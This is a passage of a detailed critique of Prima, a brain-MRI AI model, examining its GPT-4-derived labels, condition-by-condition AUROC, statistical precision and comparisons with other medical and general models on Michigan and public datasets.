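For a rare condition, missed cases distort the measured accuracy much less than false "yes" labels do. GPT-4 missed 7 of the 73 arachnoid cysts that the expert found. If 1% of all scans show such a cyst, then at that miss rate about 0.1% of the scans labelled "no" would actually show one, and an AUROC of 95% would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points.

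Systematic labelling errors can instead raise the measured accuracy, because the same procedure labelled the training and test scans. Suppose GPT-4 tends to answer "yes" to Chiari malformation whenever a report mentions that the cerebellum sits slightly low, even if the radiologist considers this normal. Prima would learn to give such scans high scores for Chiari malformation, and the test would count those scores as correct. The radiologists' own reporting habits can also raise the measured accuracy, because many of the same radiologists probably wrote reports before and after June 2023.

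Measured accuracy can also rise if the labels miss the difficult cases. A radiologist may describe a faint lesion cautiously, and GPT-4 may answer "no". The test then has fewer hard positives, and Prima's measured accuracy barely falls if it gives that scan a low score. The published check can't show which of these effects is larger, because it does not compare the 30 disagreements with Prima's scores.

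### Whether people could have labelled the scans

Lyu and colleagues defend the use of GPT-4: "Manually annotating data at this scale is not feasible." This is convincing for the training data. Even if an expert could answer all 52 questions about a report in one minute, they would need almost 3,700 hours to label UM-220K, close to two years of full-time work. Rereading the images would take many times longer.

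The argument is weaker for the test set. At the same speed, an expert could read the whole test year's reports in about 490 hours. Checking 100 reports for each of the 52 diagnoses, as the researchers did for five of them, would take less than 90 hours at a minute per report. A second radiologist could also reread the images of a few hundred patients, selected to represent the rarer conditions well, and many of the tumour diagnoses could be checked against biopsy results. Partial checks like these would show how far the reports and labels can be trusted.

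## Accuracy condition by condition in the one-year test

Prima's results varied widely between conditions. Its mean AUROC across them was 92.0% for context-aware Prima and 90.1% for MRI-only Prima. The first figure comes from the journal abstract by Lyu and colleagues, and the main text of their later preprint gives 92.1%, a difference too small to matter.

The scores for individual conditions range from 78.3% for arachnoid cyst to 99.7% for high-grade glioma, a fast-growing brain tumour. Given 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative scan, Prima would put about 3 in the wrong order for high-grade glioma and about 217 for arachnoid cyst.

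This range almost certainly belongs to the context-aware version of Prima. In the first preprint, which covers only the MRI-only version, Lyu and colleagues report a range from 76.4% for arachnoid cyst to 98.5% for Dandy-Walker malformation.

### The meaning of "± 5.5"

Lyu and colleagues report their main result as a mean AUROC of 92.0 ± 5.5%. The 5.5% is almost certainly the standard deviation of the 52 AUROCs, which describes how far individual conditions typically lie from the mean. The range from 78.3% to 99.7% fits a standard deviation of that size. If the 5.5% were a margin of error, as the number after "±" often is in medical studies, the true mean could be as low as 86.5%.

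The mean across the 52 conditions has a much smaller margin of error. If chance typically shifted each condition's AUROC by 2 points, independently of the others, it would shift the mean by 2/√52, or about 0.3 points. The real figure is somewhat larger because one scan can count towards several conditions. Kondepudi and colleagues report an average of 92.5 ± 0.4% for NeuroVFM, the laboratory's later model, over 74 MRI diagnoses from the same test year. The "±" looks like a margin of error, since 74 different conditions are unlikely to all score within a point of each other.

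So the mean is precise, but it is a poor guide to any one condition.

### Results by category

The researchers sorted the 52 labels into 15 categories and averaged the AUROCs within each.

| Category | Labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Dandy-Walker malformation, malformed corpus callosum (the bridge between the brain's halves), heterotopia (misplaced grey matter) | 96.7% |
| Inflammatory | Multiple sclerosis, neurosarcoidosis | 95.2% |
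| Childhood tumours | Brainstem glioma, ependymoma, germ cell tumour, medulloblastoma, pilocytic astrocytoma | 95.0% |
| Spine | Syrinx (a fluid-filled cavity in the spinal cord) | 94.3% |
| Surgical | Catheter, craniotomy (an opening in the skull), resection cavity | 93.5% |
| Adult tumours | Metastasis, all glioma, high-grade glioma, low-grade glioma, lymphoma, meningioma, pineal tumour, schwannoma | 92.3% |
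| Ventricular | Enlarged ventricles, intracranial hypotension (low fluid pressure) | 90.6% |
| Structural | Atrophy, brain herniation, cephalocele (brain tissue or its membranes bulging through the skull), Chiari malformation, encephalomalacia (softened, lost tissue), mass effect, midline shift, oedema (swelling) | 89.0% |
| Sellar (around the pituitary gland) | Craniopharyngioma, pituitary adenoma, Rathke's cleft cyst | 88.9% |
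| Ischaemia | Lacunar stroke, large vessel stroke, moyamoya disease, small vessel disease | 88.5% |
| Haemorrhage | Intracranial, intraventricular and subarachnoid haemorrhage | 87.7% |
| Trauma | Contusion, diffuse axonal injury, subdural haematoma | 86.6% |
| Vascular malformations | Aneurysm, arteriovenous malformation, cavernoma | 85.3% |
| Infectious | Brain abscess, viral encephalitis | 85.0% |
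| Cysts | Arachnoid cyst, colloid cyst | 77.5% |

The preprint does not specify which version of Prima these averages describe, but they must describe MRI-only Prima, which uses the images alone. Weighting each category by its number of labels gives an overall mean of 90.11%, exactly the figure for that version.

Lyu and colleagues plot the AUROCs of all 52 conditions on circular charts without printing the values. The preprint lists a supplementary table of full metrics but does not include it. A few more individual scores follow from the published averages. Syrinx is the only condition in its category, so its AUROC is the category average, 94.3%. The two cysts average 77.5% and arachnoid cyst scores 76.4%, so colloid cyst, a small growth that can block the flow of fluid in the middle of the brain, scores about 78.7%. The same calculation gives an average of about 95.8% for the two developmental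 conditions other than Dandy-Walker malformation.

A condition's category is a fairly good guide to how well Prima diagnoses it. Differences between categories account for about 70% of the variance in MRI-only Prima's 52 scores. Within a category, a condition's score is typically a little under 3 points from the mean.

### Why some conditions score higher than others

Lyu and colleagues do not explain the order of the categories, but they tested which images Prima relies on. When they withheld all T2 and FLAIR sequences from the finished model, the ten conditions whose AUROC fell most included viral encephalitis, oedema and large vessel stroke, which all look bright on such images. When they instead withheld the T1 sequences, including those with contrast agent, the ten most affected included meningioma, pituitary adenoma and metastasis, which take up the agent strongly. The researchers conclude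 that Prima uses the same kinds of images as a radiologist would.

The pattern supports that conclusion, although even the most affected conditions lost at most about 3 points. The remaining sequences probably carry much of the same information. Diffusion images, for example, are also sensitive to swelling.

The researchers also describe individual scans on which Prima missed a lesion, and they attribute the misses to unusual scanning protocols, partial views of the head and lesions that look dark. These problems could contribute to the middling scores for the sellar region, which hospitals often image with a narrow field of view, and for haemorrhage, which is dark on some sequences. But the researchers selected only a few examples, so we can't tell from them how much these problems lower the average scores.

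The number of training cases made a difference for NeuroVFM, but it doesn't fully explain the rest. MRI-only Prima scores highest on Dandy-Walker malformation, which had only 335 training cases. In this condition, the middle part of the cerebellum is small or missing and a large fluid space fills the back of the skull. This change in the brain's shape is so distinctive that it probably makes up for the lack of examples.

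An arachnoid cyst, by contrast, contains the same kind of fluid as the spaces around it and has the same brightness on nearly every sequence, so only its shape and position distinguish it. Many are also small, as are colloid cysts, which often measure about a centimetre and fill only a small part of one of Prima's compressed blocks. Size can't be the whole explanation, because multiple sclerosis lesions are small too, although patients usually have many of them in typical places.

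Label errors probably did not cause the low cyst scores, since at least 90% of GPT-4's "yes" labels for arachnoid cyst matched the expert's.

The difficulty with viral encephalitis and cavernoma may come from the embedding itself. The researchers compared test studies with their 20 most similar training studies. Dandy-Walker malformation was the most over-represented diagnosis, while viral encephalitis and cavernoma ranked near the bottom, next to small vessel disease and atrophy. Very common findings inevitably rank low because they can't be many times more frequent among similar scans than elsewhere. Encephalitis is not common, so its low rank suggests that Prima does not group encephalitis scans well. The swelling it causes can resemble a stroke or a tumour, and a radiologist may list it as only one of several possibilities.

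### The scans used for comparison

In the one-year test, the AUROC for each condition measured how well Prima separated scans with that condition from all the other scans, including those of healthy people and of patients of every age. This makes some conditions look easier to diagnose than they would be for a doctor choosing between similar diseases.

Childhood tumours show the effect most clearly. Suppose all patients with medulloblastoma were children and children made up 10% of the other patients. A model that could distinguish children's brains from adults' but could not detect tumours would score every medulloblastoma patient above every adult. If each medulloblastoma patient were paired with each of the other patients, the model would correctly rank the 90% of pairs that included an adult, and half of the remaining 10% by chance. Its AUROC would be 95%, the same as Prima's average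 for the whole category.

Prima's embeddings contain some information about age, since a small network that Lyu and colleagues trained to estimate age from them was off by 5.6 years on average. Prima may also use signs of the tumours themselves, and some patients with these tumours are adults. But the 95.0% doesn't measure how well Prima distinguishes a child with a tumour from a child without one. An AUROC calculated separately for each tumour, using only children's scans, would measure that.

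The same reasoning applies to high-grade glioma. Suppose 3% of the scans without high-grade glioma show other brain tumours. A model that always ranked scans with high-grade glioma above the other 97%, but could not tell it from other tumours at all, would still have an AUROC of 98.5%. Context-aware Prima's AUROC is 99.7%. Even if all its errors involved other tumours, it would rank a scan with high-grade glioma above one with another tumour at least 90% of the time. The patient's history may account for part of that success.

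### What the 52 labels are

Lyu and colleagues call the 52 labels "radiologic diagnoses", while the university's announcement calls them neurological conditions. Many are diseases, but at least ten are not. Mass effect means that something is pushing on the brain, and midline shift and herniation occur when the pressure becomes severe. Oedema, atrophy, encephalomalacia and enlarged ventricles are also signs with many possible causes. Catheter, craniotomy and resection cavity are signs of earlier treatment.

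These labels can still be useful. Midline shift can be an emergency whatever its cause, so a program that sorts scans by urgency should detect it. Finding a craniotomy is less useful, because the patient and the hospital usually know about the operation.

Other labels overlap. "All glioma" includes high-grade and low-grade glioma, and brainstem glioma and pilocytic astrocytoma are also gliomas. Germ cell tumours often grow in the pineal gland, which has its own label. "Intracranial haemorrhage" can include bleeding into the ventricles or under the brain's membranes, depending on how GPT-4 applied the term. A single scan taken after glioma surgery could count as positive for glioma, high-grade glioma, craniotomy, resection cavity and oedema. The 52 AUROCs are therefore not all independent of one another.

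The mean is unweighted, so the three labels for glioma and its grades together count three times as much as multiple sclerosis, and the result depends partly on which labels the researchers chose. The published category averages show how much some of these choices matter for MRI-only Prima.

| Labels included | Number | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 52 | 90.1% |
| Without the surgical category | 49 | 89.9% |
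| Without the surgical, structural and ventricular categories | 39 | 90.1% |
| Without the two cysts | 50 | 90.6% |
| Adult and childhood tumours only | 13 | 93.3% |
| Everything except those tumours | 39 | 89.0% |

Removing the categories that contain signs and traces of surgery hardly changes the mean, because the surgical labels score above average and the structural ones slightly below. Individual scores for the signs are not published, so removing whole categories also removes a few real diagnoses, such as Chiari malformation. The labels that aren't diseases therefore don't inflate the result, but it is still misleading to describe all 52 labels as diseases.

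The tumours make more difference, since they account for a quarter of the labels and lift the mean by about one point. A list with more strokes and infections and fewer tumours would probably have produced a lower mean. The researchers wanted a diverse set of diagnoses that doctors could act on, but the list leaves out every form of dementia and hippocampal sclerosis, a scarring that often causes epilepsy. Because the mean depends on which diagnoses are included, NeuroVFM's 92.5% over 74 diagnoses is hard to compare with Prima's 92.0% over 52.

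### How precise the results for rare conditions are

With only about 45 expected scans of Dandy-Walker malformation in the test set, chance could noticeably shift its AUROC. In 1982, the statisticians James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (p − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (p × n)

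Here A is the AUROC as a fraction, p is the number of scans with the condition and n is the number without it. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two scans with the condition both score higher than one without it. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one scan with the condition scores higher than two without it.

If the AUROC is 95%, Q₂ − A² is 0.0231. With 45 positive and 29,386 negative scans, the term that contains it accounts for almost all of the variance. Dividing 0.0231 by 45 gives 0.00051, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 90.6% to 99.4%.

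Doubling the number of negative scans from 29,386 would barely change the standard error, but quadrupling the number of positive scans would halve it.

| Share of scans with the condition | Positive scans | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 45 | 2.3 points | 90.6% to 99.4% |
| 1% | 294 | 0.9 points | 93.3% to 96.7% |
| 10% | 2,943 | 0.3 points | 94.4% to 95.6% |

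Lyu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 98.5% for Dandy-Walker malformation with MRI-only Prima. The formula gives a standard error of about 1.3 points at that level, so the true value could plausibly be as low as 96%. The upper end of the interval would exceed 100%, so the formula is only approximate for values this high. Repeat scans of the same patients would widen the interval.

The best score in any long list is probably a little too high. Chance raises some of the 52 results and lowers others, and a condition is more likely to come first if chance has raised its score. This matters most for rare conditions, whose scores vary most. In a second year of scans, Dandy-Walker malformation would probably still be one of Prima's easier conditions, but it might not come first again.

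Prima scored 78.3% for arachnoid cysts, at the low end of the range and almost 14 points below the mean. Chance can't explain a gap that large, because the standard error would be only about 1.6 points if 1% of the test scans showed an arachnoid cyst. Prima is therefore worse at ranking scans for this condition than for most others.

### What the clinical history adds

Adding the clinical history cut the average share of pairs ranked in the wrong order by about a fifth, from 9.9% to 8.0%.

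The conditions gained by different amounts. The standard deviation of their scores rose from 5.0 to 5.5, whereas it would have stayed at 5.0 if each had gained two points. The history probably did not help the weakest conditions most, because that would normally have brought the scores closer together.

The history helped much more at one end of the range than at the other. For arachnoid cyst, it raised the AUROC from 76.4% to 78.3%, which removed about 8% of the ranking errors. For high-grade glioma, the AUROC with the history was 99.7%. No condition scored above 98.5% without the history, so adding it removed at least 80% of the ranking errors for high-grade glioma.

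A likely reason is that the history often names the tumour, as "brain mets" does for the man with lung cancer. Doctors scan patients with a high-grade glioma repeatedly after treatment, and the stated reason for the scan may simply be "glioblastoma, follow-up". An arachnoid cyst is often found by chance in somebody with headaches, so the history for the first scan doesn't mention it.

A small number of such cases would be enough to produce the whole average gain. Suppose a condition has an AUROC of 90% from the images alone. If the diagnosis appears in the history for one in five of the positive scans, and the model then ranks those scans above every negative, the AUROC rises to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 100%, or 92%, even though the model is no better at diagnosing the other four-fifths of patients with the condition.

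The history can also help in a way that matters more to patients, by giving clues to a diagnosis without naming it. For example, "sudden weakness of the left arm" makes a stroke more likely and suggests where to look on the scan. Context-aware Prima can combine the symptom with what the embedding already contains, but it can't re-examine that part of the images, because the researchers added the history only after the transformers had finished processing the scan.

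The published averages do not separate these two effects. A classifier head trained on the history alone would show how many diagnoses Prima could get right without seeing the scan. Testing both versions only on patients without a known diagnosis would show how much the history helps when doctors need an answer. GPT-4o-mini, which extracted the history from the report, may also sometimes have copied a sentence from the findings, which would have given Prima part of the answer. Lyu and colleagues describe no check for this.

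## Comparison with other AI models

Lyu and colleagues compared MRI-only Prima with other AI models on scans from the one-year test set. In a zero-shot test, where the models scored scans for a diagnosis given only its name, Prima's AUROC was more than 25 points higher than that of some other models. When the researchers gave the other models a classifier head trained on the Michigan data, Prima's lead over the best of them shrank to about two points.

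### Scoring a diagnosis from its name

Researchers can test Prima zero-shot, without first showing it labelled examples, because it was trained to match scans with text. Its score for meningioma, for example, is the similarity between the scan and a phrase that names the tumour.

Some of the models compared with Prima belong to the CLIP family, which, like Prima, scores an image by its similarity to a text. These include two sizes of OpenAI's original CLIP (2021), which learned from captioned pictures on the web, and BLIP-2 (2023), also a general model. PubMedCLIP and BiomedCLIP (both 2023) learned from medical images, and BiomedCLIP used 15 million captioned pictures from research articles. The LLaVA models are chat models that answer questions about a picture: LLaVA-1.5 and the medical LLaVA-Med (both 2023), a 2024 version built on the language model Mistral, and LLaVA-3D (2025). Med-Flamingo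 (2023) is a medical chat model that accepts several pictures at once. All except LLaVA-3D were at least two years old when the Prima article appeared in February 2026.

For each of the 52 diagnoses, the researchers randomly drew 100 scans with the condition, or used all of them if the test year had fewer than 100. They also randomly drew an equal number of scans without the condition. Using equal numbers doesn't make a high AUROC easier to reach.

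The other models could not take in a whole MRI study, so Hollon chose the most informative type of sequence for each diagnosis. The researchers ran every slice of that sequence separately through the CLIP and LLaVA models and kept the highest score. For the CLIP family, the score was the similarity between the slice and a prompt such as "A Brain MRI scan of a patient with" the diagnosis. For the LLaVA family, the researchers asked whether the image showed the diagnosis, then divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Probabilities of 0.3 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" therefore gave a score of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. Med-Flamingo received all the slices together and answered one question about the patient.

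Lyu and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 75.7% for Prima and between 47% and 50% for the CLIP-family models, which did no better than guessing. Prima also did better than the LLaVA models and Med-Flamingo, though not on every diagnosis. Prima's lead is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. With 100 scans of each kind, chance can easily shift the AUROC for one diagnosis by three or four points, but it would shift the mean over 52 diagnoses by only about half a point.

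### How fair the zero-shot test was

The comparison favoured the other models in several ways. An expert picked the right kind of sequence for them, while Prima had to find the relevant images among all the sequences in each MRI study. The researchers also tried several prompts for each of the other models and reported the best result for each diagnosis, which tends to raise scores because some prompts do better on the test scans by luck. Their main chart shows only the best model from each family for each diagnosis.

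Other design choices also limited the competing models. A model given only one type of sequence can't compare it with the others, as radiologists often do. Using only the highest-scoring slice also lets a single misleading image decide the result. For example, if only three of a sequence's 30 slices show the tumour, but the model scores a harmless slice near the base of the skull higher, those three slices don't affect the result.

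A later experiment in the same laboratory shows how much the choice of slices can affect accuracy. In *Towards Scalable Language-Image Pre-training for 3D Medical Imaging*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2025) had models classify public brain scans as showing a stroke, one of three tumour types or a healthy brain. Guessing would give 20%. BiomedCLIP got 33.1% right when the researchers averaged its outputs over all slices, and 45.3% when they gave it only slices on which experts had marked a lesion. ConceptCLIP, a newer medical model, rose from 31.6% to 50.8%. In the Prima study, Lyu and colleagues chose the sequence for the competing models but not the slices, so those models might have scored well above 50% if the slices had been chosen too.

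That help would not be available in a hospital, where nobody has marked the lesion before the model processes the scan. Testing the models without it is therefore a fair way to find out which one works on an unprepared MRI study, but a less fair measure of what the other models can recognise in an image.

Prima also had an advantage because it was trained on Michigan scans, and the correct answers in the test came from reports written in the same hospitals. The other models were tested on unfamiliar scans, and their training on disease names came from captions written for other purposes.

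### When every model learns from Michigan's labels

To remove part of this advantage, the researchers gave the CLIP family the same final training stage as Prima. They ran every slice of a study through the CLIP model and averaged the embeddings into one. They then trained the same three-layer classifier head on these averages, using the same UM-220K labels, and tested it on the one-year test set.

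| Model | Images it learned from before this stage | Mean AUROC | Pairs ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI-only Prima | Michigan brain MRI | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| BLIP-2 | General images | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | Medical figures | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| CLIP-large | General images | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| PubMedCLIP | General, then medical images | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| CLIP-base | General images | 85.6% | 14.4% |

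The other models gained between 36 and 41 points over their zero-shot results, while Prima gained 14. The image networks stayed the same in both tests, so the other models' embeddings must already have contained much of the information needed for a diagnosis. They lacked a link between that information and the names of the diseases, which the classifier head learned from labelled examples. Prima gained less because it had already learned much of this link from the reports.

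Combining the slices differently may also have contributed to the gain. The zero-shot score came from one slice of one sequence, whereas the averages included the whole study.

Averaging is a crude way to summarise a scan. An average Michigan study has about 1,600 slices, so if a small lesion is visible on ten of them, those ten make up only 0.6% of the average. The average also discards the order of the slices and the sequence each one came from. Given these losses, it is surprising that models trained mostly on photographs or journal figures reached 88%. Many of the 52 labelled conditions probably show up on a large number of slices, as enlarged ventricles and brain atrophy do, but checking this would require these models' scores for each condition.

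Lyu and colleagues attribute Prima's remaining lead to its design and its use of whole three-dimensional studies. The test can't establish this, because Prima's transformers were also trained on Michigan scans and reports, and the rivals' image networks were not. The 2.1-point lead over BLIP-2 and BiomedCLIP reflects both the design and that extra training. The extra training does not guarantee a lead by itself, because the flat transformer in Prima's own ablations was trained on the same Michigan scans and scored 85.55%, about the same as CLIP-base.

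The differences among the other models are nearly as large as Prima's lead. CLIP-base and PubMedCLIP have image networks of the same design, but PubMedCLIP had additional training on medical images and scored 2.1 points higher. CLIP-large didn't have that training, but it has a larger network that divides the image into smaller patches, and it scored slightly higher than PubMedCLIP. A current general image model might therefore have come closer to Prima, particularly with a better method than averaging.

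Prima's two-point lead is probably real, because all the models scored the same scans and chance errors therefore largely cancel out. It also has some practical value, since Prima ranks about a sixth fewer pairs in the wrong order than BLIP-2 does. But a hospital that already has 220,000 labelled studies could get most of Prima's average accuracy from a free general-purpose model and a small classifier. For a hospital without such a collection, the zero-shot results are more relevant, and in those results Prima's training on reports makes a large difference.

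### Models and people missing from the test

In the preprint's abstract, Lyu and colleagues write that Prima outperformed "other state-of-the-art general and medical AI models". The comparison left out some of the most capable models of its time, including OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The GPT models were missing because they refused to diagnose from MRI images. This is a reasonable explanation, but a refusal does not show how accurate they would have been.

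The researchers also excluded other models built for brain MRI because their developers had not released the code or the trained model. They cite one by David Wood and colleagues that learned to detect abnormalities from scans and reports. These specialised models would have been the toughest comparison. Outperforming a model trained on web photographs shows that Prima has learned something about brain scans, but not that it learned more than another model could from similar training data.

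No radiologist took the test. The correct answers came from radiology reports, so the results can't show whether Prima is better or worse than the radiologists who wrote them.

### A direct comparison with HLIP

The most informative comparison so far is with HLIP (hierarchical attention for language-image pre-training), which Zhao and colleagues built in Hollon's laboratory. They trained HLIP and Prima on nearly the same Michigan collection of 220,993 MRI studies, so their comparison comes much closer than others to isolating the effect of model design.

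Like Prima, HLIP processes an MRI study at several levels, but it passes information between sequences earlier and more often. Eight of its 12 layers compare blocks within one sequence, and the other four, spread evenly through the network, compare blocks from all the sequences directly. Prima compares sequences only after reducing each one to a summary. HLIP also takes in the images without Prima's separate compression step and uses smaller blocks (16 by 16 pixels in the plane of the slice, instead of 32 by 32). Training HLIP took about one day on eight graphics processors.

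Zhao and colleagues tested the models on Pub-Brain-5, a set of 18,343 studies they assembled from public collections. It contains 3,984 studies of healthy brains, 2,871 of acute strokes, 1,614 of gliomas, 1,141 of meningiomas and 8,733 of metastases. Every model had to work from the names of the conditions, without labelled examples. Because the groups differ so much in size, they reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of correct answers within each group.

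| Model | Disease or healthy (guessing: 50%) | Which of three tumours (guessing: 33%) | Which of all five groups (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLIP | 84.5% | 63.3% | 63.9% |
| Plain transformer, trained on Michigan data | 75.6% | 45.7% | 43.4% |
| Prima, retrained | 75.9% | 42.8% | 31.6% |
| BiomedCLIP | 69.0% | 50.4% | 31.5% |
| ConceptCLIP | 71.1% | 35.7% | 30.9% |

Prima came second at telling diseased brains from healthy ones. But when it had to choose among all five groups, it did no better than BiomedCLIP, which had never trained on the Michigan scans. HLIP scored twice as high as Prima on this task.

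This seems to contradict the first zero-shot test, in which Prima was far ahead of BiomedCLIP. The difference between the metrics may be part of the explanation. AUROC measures how well a model ranks scans for one diagnosis at a time, whereas the five-way test compares the model's scores for different diagnoses on the same scan. Suppose a model gives every scan a similarity of 0.5 with the word "metastasis", and a similarity with "stroke" of 0.4 if the scan shows a stroke and 0.2 if it doesn't. Its AUROC for stroke is 100%, yet it would call every stroke a metastasis. A classifier head can correct such an imbalance, so the weak result does not mean that Prima's embeddings fail to distinguish the diseases.

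The scans also differed. Many of the glioma images come from a public collection that removes the skull, and Prima's training on ordinary hospital scans would not have included such images. Zhao and colleagues point out that BiomedCLIP and ConceptCLIP had probably been trained on images from that collection that appeared in published articles. But the scans were as unfamiliar to HLIP as to Prima, and HLIP performed much better.

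This comparison calls for some caution because the researchers retrained Prima from the published instructions instead of running the released version, and the result may differ from the original. Lyu and Hollon co-wrote both papers, so the team knew the method well, but it also had an interest in showing that its new model was better.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Prima's accuracy at telling strokes from healthy brains was 78.8% on the full test but 61.2% on a smaller version with lesion markings. The smaller version contains all the healthy scans and 83% of the strokes. Leaving out the other strokes could have lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points, so something else must have changed between the two runs. Prima's score on the five-way test was nearly the same in both, at 31.6% and 31.4%, which makes that result more dependable.

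HLIP's large lead supports the view that design matters as well as data. It doesn't show that HLIP would lead Prima by as much with trained classifier heads. Zhao and colleagues tested HLIP on the 52 diagnoses in about 23,000 Michigan studies from one year, but in that test they compared it only with the plain transformer.

### NeuroVFM and the general models of 2025

*Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports that NeuroVFM outscored Prima by 3.87 points, nearly twice Prima's lead over BLIP-2.

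NeuroVFM learned its embeddings without any reports. Kondepudi and colleagues describe a training method that hides about 85% of each scan and has the model predict a list of numbers describing the content of the missing part, rather than its individual pixels. To do this well, the model has to learn how a brain is arranged and how disease changes it. A full training run took fewer than 1,000 hours of graphics processor time, compared with about 9,600 for Prima. A model can evidently learn useful embeddings without matching scans to reports, but one that has never seen text can't score a diagnosis from its name.

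Kondepudi and colleagues also compared NeuroVFM with general-purpose models, which the Prima test had not included. By then, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered questions about MRI scans. The researchers selected 300 MRI and CT studies, balanced among urgent, routine and unremarkable cases. Each model listed the important findings, and a language model then used that list and the reason for the scan to assign a level of urgency. NeuroVFM needed a language model to write its findings, so the researchers trained the open-source Qwen3 on Michigan reports.

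NeuroVFM was better than both general models at assigning urgency. Its reports had errors in about 10% of the key findings, compared with 20% for GPT-5. Three experts who did not know which model had written each report preferred NeuroVFM's more than twice as often. All three were authors of the paper, and Hollon alone counted the errors.

The general models received less of each study than NeuroVFM. The researchers gave them every second slice, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, from up to 15 sequences for GPT-5 and only four for Claude, because these services limit how much they accept. NeuroVFM's lead may come partly from receiving complete scans, which is a real advantage in practice but could shrink as general models accept more images.

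### Neuro-VL and GPT-5.4

There are signs that this has already happened. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* presents Neuro-VL, a model that can answer questions and write reports, trained on about 910,000 MRI and CT studies from Michigan. Its developers tested it on NeuroBench, a set of 31,975 questions about where an abnormality is, what it looks like and what it probably is. The scans came from Michigan and from 24 public datasets covering 21 countries.

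The researchers sorted the questions into 17 combinations of task and scan collection. On average across these combinations, Neuro-VL was 15.9 percentage points more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 16.9 points more accurate than Google's Gemma 4 and 23.0 points more accurate than NeuroVFM. GPT-5.4 therefore beat NeuroVFM by about 7 points, although NeuroVFM had outperformed GPT-5 in the earlier study.

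The reversal has several possible causes. GPT-5.4 is a newer model, and this time the researchers gave it all the slices of each scan. NeuroVFM was also at a disadvantage because it can't answer questions. It wrote a list of findings, and GPT-5.4 then answered each question from that list without seeing the images. If the question was about the edge of a lesion and the list included only its location, GPT-5.4 had to guess. The result does not show that GPT-5.4 recognises diseases better than NeuroVFM.

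The question format also gave Neuro-VL some advantage. GPT-5-family models wrote many of the test questions from radiologists' reports, and models from the same family had written Neuro-VL's training questions from Michigan reports. The public datasets without reports are a better check in this respect because their answers come from existing diagnoses and lesion outlines.

Neuro-VL's test was stricter than Prima's in one way. If a patient had scans from both before and after the July 2025 cut-off, the researchers kept all of that patient's scans out of the training set. Neuro-VL therefore could not score well by recognising a patient from an earlier scan, as Prima might have done.

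The developers also tested whether leading questions could mislead the models. On 320 scans reported as normal, GPT-5.4 reported no serious abnormality 87.7% of the time when the question was neutral. This fell to 51.4% when the question assumed an abnormality and named its location, while Neuro-VL stayed above 95%. Prima's MRI-only version can't be misled this way because it takes no questions, but its context-aware version also uses the patient's history. A similar test with misleading histories would show how easily they change that version's scores.

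Prima was not tested on NeuroBench, and its fixed list of 52 scores would not fit most of the benchmark's questions. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* uses Prima's methods for labelling and summarising reports but gives no results for Prima itself. There is still no direct comparison between Prima and a leading general model. The version of GPT-5.4 tested on NeuroBench dates from March 2026, and general models improve quickly.

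### Tests by other groups

All comparisons with Prima come from the laboratory that built it. The team promised to release the trained model and its code for research, so other hospitals should be able to test it on their own scans. No outside group appears to have published such a test.

Other groups have tested NeuroVFM, which was trained on scans from the same health system as Prima, and their results suggest that a model's lead depends partly on where the test scans come from. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) introduces Neuro-JEPA, a model trained on T1, T2 and FLAIR sequences. It did better than NeuroVFM on scans from New York University (NYU), its home institution, and on scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, which were new to both models, but its margin was much larger at NYU. The researchers take this as a sign of the limits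 of training in a single health system, which could also apply to Prima's lead at Michigan.

NeuroVFM did far worse on a small set of African scans. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) reports a test of whether models could distinguish dementia, Parkinson's disease and healthy brains. On 75 scans with T1 and T2 images, NeuroVFM had a balanced accuracy of 33.3%, the same as guessing, because it labelled almost every patient as having dementia. A transformer trained end to end for the task reached 48.2%. NeuroVFM's AUROC was 55.6%, so its scores also ranked patients poorly, and changing the threshold would not have helped much.

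This is weak evidence about Prima because the set was tiny and neither dementia nor Parkinson's disease is among Prima's 52 diagnoses. Parkinson's disease in particular often looks normal on a routine MRI, so the task was much harder than finding a large tumour. But NeuroVFM had outperformed general image models on public dementia and Parkinson's datasets in tests by Kondepudi and colleagues, and that success did not carry over to these patients.

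## Tests on public datasets and the 97.5% figure

Prima has advantages on the one-year test set that it would not have at another hospital, because its training data came from the same health system and was labelled with the same software. UM-220K does include studies from other medical centres in Michigan and elsewhere in the United States, but Lyu and colleagues don't report results for those scans separately.

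Testing on scans from other institutions removes most of these advantages, and the correct answers don't depend on Michigan's reports. Michigan's scans were labelled as glioma if GPT-4 found that diagnosis in a radiologist's report, while in one of the public datasets the diagnosis came from a pathologist who examined tissue from the tumour.

### Sensitivity on four datasets

Lyu and colleagues ran Prima on four public datasets without further training. They measured the sensitivity of Prima's existing classifier head for the relevant diagnosis.

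| Dataset | Who is in it | Diagnosis scored | Sensitivity | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS 2021 | 2,040 patients with glioma, from many hospitals | Glioma | 97.53% | 2.5% |
| Acute stroke dataset | 2,888 patients admitted to Johns Hopkins with a stroke | Large vessel stroke | 89.80% | 10.2% |
| NYUMets | Patients with brain metastases at New York University | Metastasis | 88.34% | 11.7% |
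| UCSF metastases | Patients treated with focused radiation at the University of California San Francisco | Metastasis | 81.74% | 18.3% |

The patient numbers are for the complete datasets. The preprints don't give the number of scans Prima scored from each, so the margins of error are unknown. If Prima had scored 1,000 glioma scans, for example, the margin of error for the 97.53% would be about one percentage point.

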